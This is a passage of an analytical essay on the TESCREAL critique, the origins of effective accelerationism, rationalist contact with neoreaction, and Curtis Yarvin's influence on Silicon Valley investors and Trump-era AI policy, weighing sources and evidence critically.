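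The paper ends with an engineering argument that does not depend on Huxley. Gebru and Torres say that nobody can design proper tests for a system with no defined purpose, so an AI meant to do everything is inherently unsafe. They argue that researchers should build systems with a clear scope instead.

The harder claim is that first-wave attitudes survived along with the personal ties. Gebru and Torres cite messages from 1996 in which leading members of the Extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence. The messages are damning about the people who wrote them, and the connection to first-wave attitudes is obvious. Gebru and Torres also cite a system for scoring people that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested. It deducted points for an IQ of 100 and awarded them only for an IQ above 120, and it gave low value to people working on poverty or climate change. The system used IQ to rank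 people, though it did not rank races or propose to control anyone's children.

Some of their other examples are weaker. Bjarnason, in *AI and Esoteric Fascism*, reproduces a passage in which they quote a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, among possible threats to humanity's future, though he went on to note that IQ scores had been rising for a century. The same passage quotes Yudkowsky on falling IQs in Norway, but he had written that the fall shows up within families and so is "not due to immigration or dysgenic reproduction". At most, the quotation shows that he was familiar with the eugenic explanation, which he rejected.

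Another case shows that researchers can adopt an idea without its original politics. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, cited a definition of intelligence by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson in his 2008 doctoral thesis, and Microsoft researchers later used her work in a paper on "sparks" of AGI. The definition came from a statement that 52 academics had signed in defence of *The Bell Curve*, Charles Murray's 1994 book, which critics accused of supporting racist policies. A critic can fairly ask why neither Legg nor the Microsoft researchers looked into where the definition came from, but they could have used it without accepting anything in the book about race.

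### A separate charge from neoreaction

Even proof that AGI has roots in eugenics would not connect it to Yarvin or Land. Eugenics had socialist, liberal and conservative supporters, many of whom believed in democracy, which neoreactionaries reject. Neither Jaiswal's summary nor Globaia's guide gives Land, Yarvin or neoreaction any part in the paper's argument, and neither mentions e/acc. Jaiswal does list Andreessen among the billionaires who share the bundle's vision of the future.

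The two charges overlap on equality. Someone who already believes that intelligence is largely inherited and differs between races will find Yarvin's doubts about equal potential appealing. But that belief is much older and far more widespread than neoreaction. If a technologist holds it, that is evidence of hostility to equality, which is bad in itself, but not evidence that they learned it from Yarvin.

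Some writers combine the charges anyway. Bjarnason calls the AI boom "an outright Neo-Nazi project" and supports this with resemblances, saying that both movements promise an escape from the material world and are obsessed with Greenland. Such resemblances are weak evidence, since Christianity also promises an escape from the material world. Torres describes a more varied ancestry. *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, adds the Russian Cosmists of the nineteenth century to the eugenicists. The movement could have taken its dreams of space from the Cosmists and its interest in IQ from the eugenicists, so a critic still has to say which beliefs came from which source.

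### How Torres brings in e/acc

Torres had already written about e/acc in December 2023, in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. The article describes e/acc as a variant of the TESCREAL bundle and its quarrel with longtermism as a "family dispute". Torres writes that on a map of ideologies five feet square, effective altruism and accelerationism would be about an inch apart, and AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased algorithms and exploited workers, would be three feet from both.

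The evidence for this is mostly textual. Ord extends the Kardashev scale, Verdon's measure of progress, to a civilisation that harnesses the whole universe. Verdon says stagnation is more dangerous than growth, and MacAskill also treats stagnation as a grave threat. Both camps favour larger populations and settlement in space, both talk of preserving consciousness, and neither insists that future minds be biological. Verdon ultimately wants to maximise energy use, while longtermists want to maximise value, but Torres thinks their futures would look almost the same in practice.

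Torres finds the closest match in Extropianism. The Extropians combined transhumanism with free markets and proposed a "proactionary principle", which requires anyone judging a new technology to count the harm of not creating it. Andreessen's claim that slowing AI causes deaths follows the same reasoning. Verdon named his AI company Extropic and says e/acc adds "pinches of cosmism" to accelerationism.

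The article mentions Land once and Yarvin not at all. Torres calls Land a far-right racist, says that e/acc has "some connection" to him, and then turns to Verdon's thermodynamics. So although people often cite Torres alongside the critics who trace e/acc to neoreaction, this article gives a competing account of its origins. If Verdon's optimism, libertarianism and taste for the cosmic came from the Extropians, Land's influence explains less of e/acc. The name Extropic and Verdon's phrase "technocapital singularity" are the same kind of evidence, since each shows that he knew a tradition's vocabulary. He probably drew on both traditions.

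Torres writes in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Andreessen's Twitter profile for a while included the word "TESCREAList". He was presumably teasing his critics, so it would be unwise to treat the word as a confession.

### Fear and enthusiasm in one bundle

Yudkowsky thinks AI built with present knowledge would kill everyone, and he wants a ban. Andreessen thinks delay will kill people whom AI could have saved. Gebru and Torres put both men in the TESCREAL bundle and describe utopia and apocalypse as two sides of the same coin, because each side believes AGI will determine humanity's future.

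Yudkowsky's career lends this some support. When he founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, its stated mission was "to accelerate toward artificial intelligence", and he came to fear the technology later. Torres also quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI. When someone on Twitter asked whether there was an e/acc for everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance, Bensinger replied that the usual word for such a person was "doomer". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc" about everything except human-level AI.

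Ozy Brennan accepts part of this in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan writes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen can argue with each other because both assume that human minds are not unique, the future will soon become very strange, and intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because they agree about voting and free speech. An outsider new to transhumanism could use the acronym to find those hidden assumptions.

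Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone taking part in it. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Another may work on preventing pandemics and give a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the same point by saying that he had never met a cosmist, yet was apparently in cahoots with them.

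Brennan also thinks Torres mistakes thought experiments for plans. Longtermist philosophers discuss whether a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could justify killing people now, but most of them take a "yes" as a sign of an error in the reasoning and look for it. This is a fair reply to the charge that longtermism is dangerous. Brennan doesn't discuss the charge of eugenic ancestry, so the Extropian messages and the IQ scores still need an answer.

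The philosopher Seth Lazar has called the TESCREAL thesis "highly polemical" and said it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". That reply doesn't address the complaint about the missing strands, which is more serious because anyone who includes only transhumanists in a history of AGI is bound to conclude that they were behind it.

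The TESCREAL bundle is most misleading about policy. Torres says accelerationists and longtermists are practically indistinguishable, which may be true of their hopes for the far future, but the dispute that matters to governments is whether to restrict AI now. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. On that question, Torres is much closer to Yudkowsky than either is to Andreessen.

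Critics have aimed the argument at the cautious side at least as often as at accelerationists. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) records that some AI ethics researchers used the argument to question the legitimacy of alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Whose Safety?* (2026) applies it to the AI safety movement and argues that the "humanity" this movement wants to save leaves out Black and marginalised people. Even if that is a good criticism of AI safety, it can't be evidence that accelerationism in particular is far-right.

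### Neoreactionaries among the rationalists

Of the seven groups, the rationalists have the best-known history of contact with neoreaction. Their community grew up around Overcoming Bias, a blog founded in 2006 where the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote, and then around LessWrong, which split off from it in 2009. Yarvin was an early commenter on Overcoming Bias. In 2010 he and Hanson debated futarchy, Hanson's proposal that voters should choose a society's goals and betting markets would determine the policies for reaching them. Both men were impatient with existing democracy, but Hanson's scheme keeps elections, which Yarvin wanted to abolish.

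Neoreactionaries also commented on LessWrong, where some users were already discussing eugenics and evolutionary psychology. The closest personal link was Michael Anissimov, who had handled media for the Singularity Institute. He became a neoreactionary and helped start a blog called More Right, a play on LessWrong. His move shows that someone could pass from one circle to the other without much difficulty, but not that the institute had changed its views.

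Neoreactionaries got a hearing partly because of how rationalists argue. The New Yorker writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus reported in 2020 that rationalists would rather discuss and refute vile ideas than let them become forbidden knowledge. He also thought they had "given safe harbor to some genuinely egregious ideas", including scientific racism and neoreaction. But rationalists have tried to suppress some ideas they consider dangerous to know, including thought experiments about AI, so they can't convincingly claim that their principles required them to give race science a hearing.

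Leading rationalists rejected neoreaction. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, whose blog Slate Star Codex became the community's main meeting place besides LessWrong, first wrote a long exposition of reactionary thought and then, in October 2013, an even longer rebuttal, the "Anti-Reactionary FAQ". He examined the movement's historical claims one at a time, for example citing rebellions and disputed successions against the claim that traditional monarchies were stable and secure. Yudkowsky, responding the same year to a TechCrunch article about neoreaction, denied that More Right was an acknowledged offshoot of LessWrong and described his site as explicitly pro-Enlightenment. He added that he had found Alexander's rebuttal convincing and had not looked into the subject further.

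In the 2016 LessWrong survey, only 28 of 3,060 respondents, or 0.92 per cent, called themselves neoreactionary. The survey was voluntary, some neoreactionaries had probably left for their own blogs by then, and the question would not have counted anyone who shared Yarvin's opinions on race but not on monarchy. Even so, the figure makes it very hard to describe the community as neoreactionary. It is weaker evidence of how much of neoreaction came from LessWrong. Neoreaction was a small movement, so a tiny fraction of LessWrong's readers could have made up a noticeable part of it.

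The critics' better complaint is that an interest in race and heredity lasted longer than the flirtation with monarchy. In 2024 the Guardian reported on a conference at a Berkeley venue that rationalists use. The guests included a self-described "liberal eugenicist" and speakers whom the newspaper linked to racist and misogynistic views. Alexander's rebuttal could not settle this complaint, because it was mainly about history and government. A reader could accept everything it says about monarchy and still believe that races differ in inborn intelligence. A guest list is a poor measure of how common that belief is among rationalists, which is a separate question from how many of them are neoreactionaries.

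### Where this leaves accelerationism

LessWrong had contact with neoreaction but did not fill with AI accelerationists, which is evidence against the idea that such contact produces them. Its best-known writer became the best-known advocate of stopping AI. E/acc was invented to oppose rationalists and effective altruists, and The New Atlantis describes its name as a jab at effective altruism. Yarvin's ideas aren't needed to explain why e/acc caught on among technologists who don't work on AI, since the magazine reports that they were tired of public suspicion of their industry.

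Neoreactionary ideas and jokes could still have reached e/acc's founders indirectly, through acquaintances in the "postrationalist" scene on Twitter. Some people who drifted away from the rationalists formed this looser scene, and e/acc began on Twitter too. Showing that the ideas spread this way would require posts or recollections from the founders themselves.

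## Curtis Yarvin, technology investors and the turn to Trump

Yarvin's ties to wealthy investors are much better documented than any contact between him and e/acc's founders. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, gave seed money to Tlon, according to The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin’s Cranky Yearnings*. Yarvin started Tlon in 2013 to develop Urbit, his attempt to rebuild personal computing from scratch. Andreessen's firm also invested in Tlon. The blog post *Technofascism* (2026) says Thiel spent years "funding a blogger", but his money went to the blogger's software company, and investors often back founders whose politics they don't share.

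Thiel also knew Yarvin socially. In emails that BuzzFeed News published in 2017, Yarvin told the Breitbart editor Milo Yiannopoulos that he had watched the 2016 election at Thiel's house and that Thiel was "fully enlightened, just plays it very carefully". The emails are good evidence of contact but weaker evidence of what Thiel believed, because Yarvin had an obvious reason to boast. Thiel had already written in a 2009 essay for the libertarian Cato Institute that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible". Yarvin had been blogging for two years by then, so Thiel may have read him. The essay is hostile to democracy, but it describes a libertarian's loss of faith in politics and suggests escaping to cyberspace, outer space or the sea, rather than proposing a state run like a company.

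Andreessen is one of Yarvin's better-known readers, along with Thiel and J. D. Vance, according to a May 2025 Washington Post story reprinted in The Spokesman-Review. The next month, Ava Kofman reported in a New Yorker profile of Yarvin that Andreessen had begun quoting his "good friend" Yarvin on the need for a founder-like figure to take charge of the federal bureaucracy. This is Andreessen's closest link to neoreaction, since it combines friendship, reading and approval of a political idea. But the report came more than a year and a half after his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which praised liberal democracy. Wanting a president to control his agencies is also very different from wanting to abolish elections.

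Vance publicly named Yarvin as a source on a conservative podcast in September 2021, while running for the Senate in Ohio (Prokop, 2022, *Who is Curtis Yarvin, the monarchist, anti-democracy blogger?*). HowTheLightGetsIn's *The history of ideas since 1789 is an endless record* quotes him as beginning, "There's this guy, Curtis Yarvin". He went on to say that Trump should fire every mid-level civil servant, replace them with his own people, and defy the courts if they tried to stop him.

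Vance had worked for one of Thiel's investment firms. The Nation's *The Reactionary Prophet of Silicon Valley* reports that Thiel's political committee gave $15 million each to the 2022 campaigns of Vance and Blake Masters, who also cited Yarvin. *Where J.D. Vance Gets His Weird, Terrifying Techno-Authoritarian Ideas* (Duran, 2024) argues that Yarvin inspired both Thiel and Vance. The donations can't establish that, because Thiel had other reasons to support a former employee. The podcast is much stronger evidence of Yarvin's influence, at least on Vance.

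### From the blog to the government

The best evidence for Yarvin's influence on policy comes from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk used to cut federal staff and agencies in early 2025. Yarvin had been calling for the mass retirement of federal employees since 2008, later under the slogan "Retire All Government Employees". The Bulwark quotes a senior DOGE adviser who told the Washington Post that Yarvin had given the "most crisp articulation" of the project, and that it was an "open secret" that everyone in policymaking roles had read him. Some DOGE staff also used his term "the Cathedral".

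The adviser was describing colleagues, so critics are right to take the remark seriously. It shows that officials read Yarvin and found him useful, but not that they would have acted differently without him. Conservatives had wanted to shrink the civil service for decades, and in October 2020, almost a year before Vance's podcast appearance, Trump signed the Schedule F order to make many officials easier to fire. Yarvin had not met Musk as of January 2025, although the New York Times reported in July 2025 that Musk had consulted him about starting a third party.

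Yarvin was also unhappy with the result and didn't recognise DOGE as his plan. He had proposed retiring officials on full pay to replace the regime, not to save money. In March 2025 he gave the administration a C-minus, and he later compared DOGE's attitude to that of an "incel" who is angry with a woman for refusing him.

Scholars and journalists disagree about how much weight to give Yarvin. *Reactionary Bricolage* (Rosenberg, 2026) ranks him among the most influential intellectuals of the American right and says he has influenced powerful figures in the Trump administration. The wider critical case has also found a large audience, and *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'* (Hendrix, 2026) introduces Duran's book on "Silicon Valley fascism" as a New York Times bestseller. Yarvin told the New York Times that his relationship with Vance was "definitely overstated", and that his ideas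 spread mostly through young staffers who spend their lives online. He may have been protecting Vance, but his remark about young staffers fits what the DOGE adviser said.

In The New Yorker's *The Man Who Thinks Trump Should Be King* (2025), a podcast about her profile of Yarvin, Kofman said his influence on the right "maybe can't be overstated". But she also said he gets many of his ideas from talking to powerful people in Silicon Valley and Washington. If so, a resemblance between his blog and an investor's opinions could mean that the investor influenced him. Only dated statements, such as Vance's, can show who influenced whom.

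The Bulwark suggests that Yarvin gave investors a "permission structure", a set of justifications that lets people change their views and behaviour. A founder already irritated by diversity training could read about the Cathedral and conclude that he was resisting a system of domination. This seems more accurate than calling Yarvin a mastermind, but it is hard to test. People ready to change sides would probably have found some justification without him, and only their own accounts could show that his made a difference.

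Beauchamp (2026), in *The unbearable emptiness of Curtis Yarvin*, accepts that Yarvin has influenced Vance, Thiel and Musk but thinks there is nothing to learn from his work. One example is Yarvin's claim that American parties have become armies and elections a contest for power. Beauchamp replies that every election is a contest for power, and that Yarvin never says what makes American ones more warlike than Sweden's. That vagueness may have helped Yarvin, because officials can find encouragement in his writing for almost anything they already want to do. It also makes it difficult to trace a particular policy to him.

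### What Yarvin thinks of AI

Yarvin, the founder of neoreaction, uses AI heavily and says he is in the process of stopping his own developers from writing code by hand. But in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Peter McCormack, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he describes AI's effects on society as a kind of curse. If e/acc's enthusiasm for AI came from neoreaction, one would expect Yarvin to share it.

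Yarvin compares AI to the discovery of oil. When a country strikes oil, buying goods abroad becomes easier than making them at home. Local industries shrink, a few people produce most of the national income, and everyone else has to use political power to get a share of it. He expects AI to do something similar to translators, lawyers, accountants and graphic designers, with a small group becoming very rich while demand for other people's labour disappears.

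Yarvin concludes that governments should stop trying to maximise GDP and instead aim to ensure that every healthy person has work that somebody wants done. He also thinks that if our political and financial systems worked well, "they wouldn't constantly need technological advances to bail us out". These views do little to support Andreessen's case for growth or Verdon's for using more energy. The Bulwark calls Yarvin's outlook techno-pessimism.

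Yarvin holds far-right views alongside his worries about AI. In the same interview, he complains about "population replacement" and describes the left as a predator.

### The party for Land

Wolf Tivy, the founder of Palladium, hosted the 2026 party in San Francisco where Yarvin and Land met, according to VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment*. VICE's reporter heard that the mansion where it was held belonged to David Holz, the founder of the AI image company Midjourney. The guests included Grimes and Max Novendstern, who co-founded the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin with Sam Altman. Yarvin's appearance on stage was not originally planned, and the researcher Sam Venis, a guest, said he had suggested it to Tivy.

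Venis asked the two men how the Dark Enlightenment had changed. Land said Yarvin's model of government was still "completely unsurpassed." He said he would love to see the world break up into microstates, but that nobody expected this in the short term. Outside, the podcaster Justin Murphy was more cheerful, saying "We've got AI! We've got crypto! We've got power!" and suggesting that the evening marked the end of the dissident right.

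Land clearly still believed in neocameralism, and people with good connections in the AI industry were happy to honour him anyway. Their tie to him is personal and recent. Murphy's remark shows that having allies in power was enough for him, while Land was still waiting for a different kind of state.

### A right wing older than the blog

Some historians of the technology industry would start the story long before Yarvin. *Technofascism* cites George Gilder, whom it calls the industry's favourite intellectual of the 1990s. Gilder made his name in the Reagan years as an advocate of tax cuts. He believed that entrepreneurs drove civilisation forward and that feminism was a catastrophe, and Andreessen's manifesto lists him among its "patron saints". People in Silicon Valley could therefore draw on Gilder to combine hero-worship of founders with conservative views on the family more than a decade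 before neoreaction existed.

Thiel's politics are just as old. He co-founded the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, in 1987, and in 1995 he and David Sacks published *The Diversity Myth*, an attack on multiculturalism at universities. Toscano (2026), in *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, treats these as early steps in a decades-long campaign. Its central complaint is that Silicon Valley and liberal academics have drawn engineers away from their proper work of serving American and Western supremacy, as they did in the Second World War and the Cold War. Toscano finds the same complaint in posters that Palantir put up on elite campuses in April 2025.

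Crooked Timber's *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023) points out that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson described the faith that technology leads "relentlessly toward a better world" in a book published well before Andreessen's manifesto. On this reading, Andreessen was writing down what people around him already thought.

These histories support a right-wing origin other than neoreaction. Gilder wanted lower taxes and traditional families under an elected government. Cold War engineering depended on a large, powerful state, which is almost the opposite of Yarvin's patchwork of small companies. Yarvin did find a receptive audience in Silicon Valley, partly because he had started from the same libertarian books as many of his readers, though he went on to advocate monarchy.

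The older tradition never represented all of Silicon Valley, either. The region voted heavily for Democrats throughout this period, and Andreessen endorsed Hillary Clinton in 2016. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* suggests that Americans tolerated the valley's stranger ideologies for decades in a tacit bargain, because the people who held them kept producing remarkable technology.

Toscano also warns against paying too much attention to what the tech right says. He argues that governments of both parties built most of the legal and technical tools that far-right politicians now use. This is a useful point, since an agency can buy surveillance software without holding any philosophy. His term "technofascism" is less useful for judging accelerationists, because it is too broad to explain where the wish to build AI faster came from. He applies the criticism even to Dario Amodei, the head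 of Anthropic, for wanting permanent American dominance, although Anthropic warns that AI could be catastrophic.

### Why Andreessen backed Trump

Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, explained their support for Trump on their firm's podcast in July 2024. They objected to a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which would have taxed wealthy founders and investors on increases in the value of shares they had not sold. They also objected to the Biden administration's lawsuits against companies in cryptocurrency, a field in which their firm had invested heavily, and feared the administration's approach to AI. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

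In January 2025 Andreessen gave the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat a more personal explanation. He said Democrats had broken an unwritten deal in which founders became rich, supported liberal causes, gave their money away and received public admiration for it.

Andreessen's stated reasons explain the timing of his turn to Trump. The tax proposal, the lawsuits and the AI order all came under Biden, and each threatened his firm's business. Yarvin had been blogging since 2007, but Andreessen was still supporting a Democrat in 2016. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, since somebody who had stopped believing in democracy might prefer to talk about taxes.

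The new administration gave the investors much of what they wanted. Trump made Sacks, Thiel's former co-author, his chief adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen's firm to become a senior adviser on AI policy. Sobchak describes Andreessen as an official adviser to the White House. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, he promised faster permits for data centres and fewer regulations, and that December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

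Vance explained the thinking behind this at a summit in Paris in February 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said. He argued that AI would make workers more productive and would not replace them, whereas Yarvin expects it to make many of them unnecessary. Vance had cited Yarvin more openly than any other politician, but on AI he sided with the investors.

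### Has acceleration become a Republican cause?

A Republican White House made fast AI development its policy, but Republican voters did not embrace accelerationism. In a 2025 Pew survey, about half of both Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill.

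Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, campaigned against the ban and later signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Yarvin's speaker biography for the HowTheLightGetsIn festival lists Bannon, Thiel and Vance among his readers. The biography was written to promote him, so its claim that he has "profoundly influenced" American politics deserves some caution. But if the list is right, Yarvin's readers include people on opposite sides of the argument about AI.

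Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that by March 2026 Trump was accepting some regulation on child safety and on the electricity costs of data centres. It attributes this small shift to public discontent with "tech oligarchs" before the midterm elections. Trump still wanted American dominance in AI and to override state laws.

Some Democrats have also helped the industry. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill in September 2024 that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. In his last week as president, Biden signed an order to open federal land to AI data centres. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that began in 2025 with more than $100 million and supports candidates from either party who favour light regulation. Industries commonly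 fund candidates from both parties, but this would be an odd strategy for people who mainly wanted to replace democracy.

In *The Tech Right Is Over*, Brock (2026) argued in September that the alliance had ended. Thiel had moved his family to Buenos Aires in April, and Argentina's government had proposed thirty-year guarantees against regulatory change for foreign investors, including those building AI data centres. Brock acknowledges there is no evidence Thiel drafted or openly supported the plan. His larger point is that a rich man who leaves one country still needs another government to enforce his contracts and keep the power on, which is also a problem for Yarvin's scheme. But one investor's move is weak evidence that a whole movement has ended.

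The midterms in November were a better test of loyalty. After Democrats won heavily, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Politico that he had been a Democrat all his life and that his company's products were "essentially progressive". Toscano finds this improbable, but notes that Karp and Palantir had already given money to Democrats including Kamala Harris and Hakeem Jeffries. Yarvin wrote in response to the defeat that the Republicans had one election left, and that they must win it in a way that destroyed the Democratic Party "as an effective historical force".
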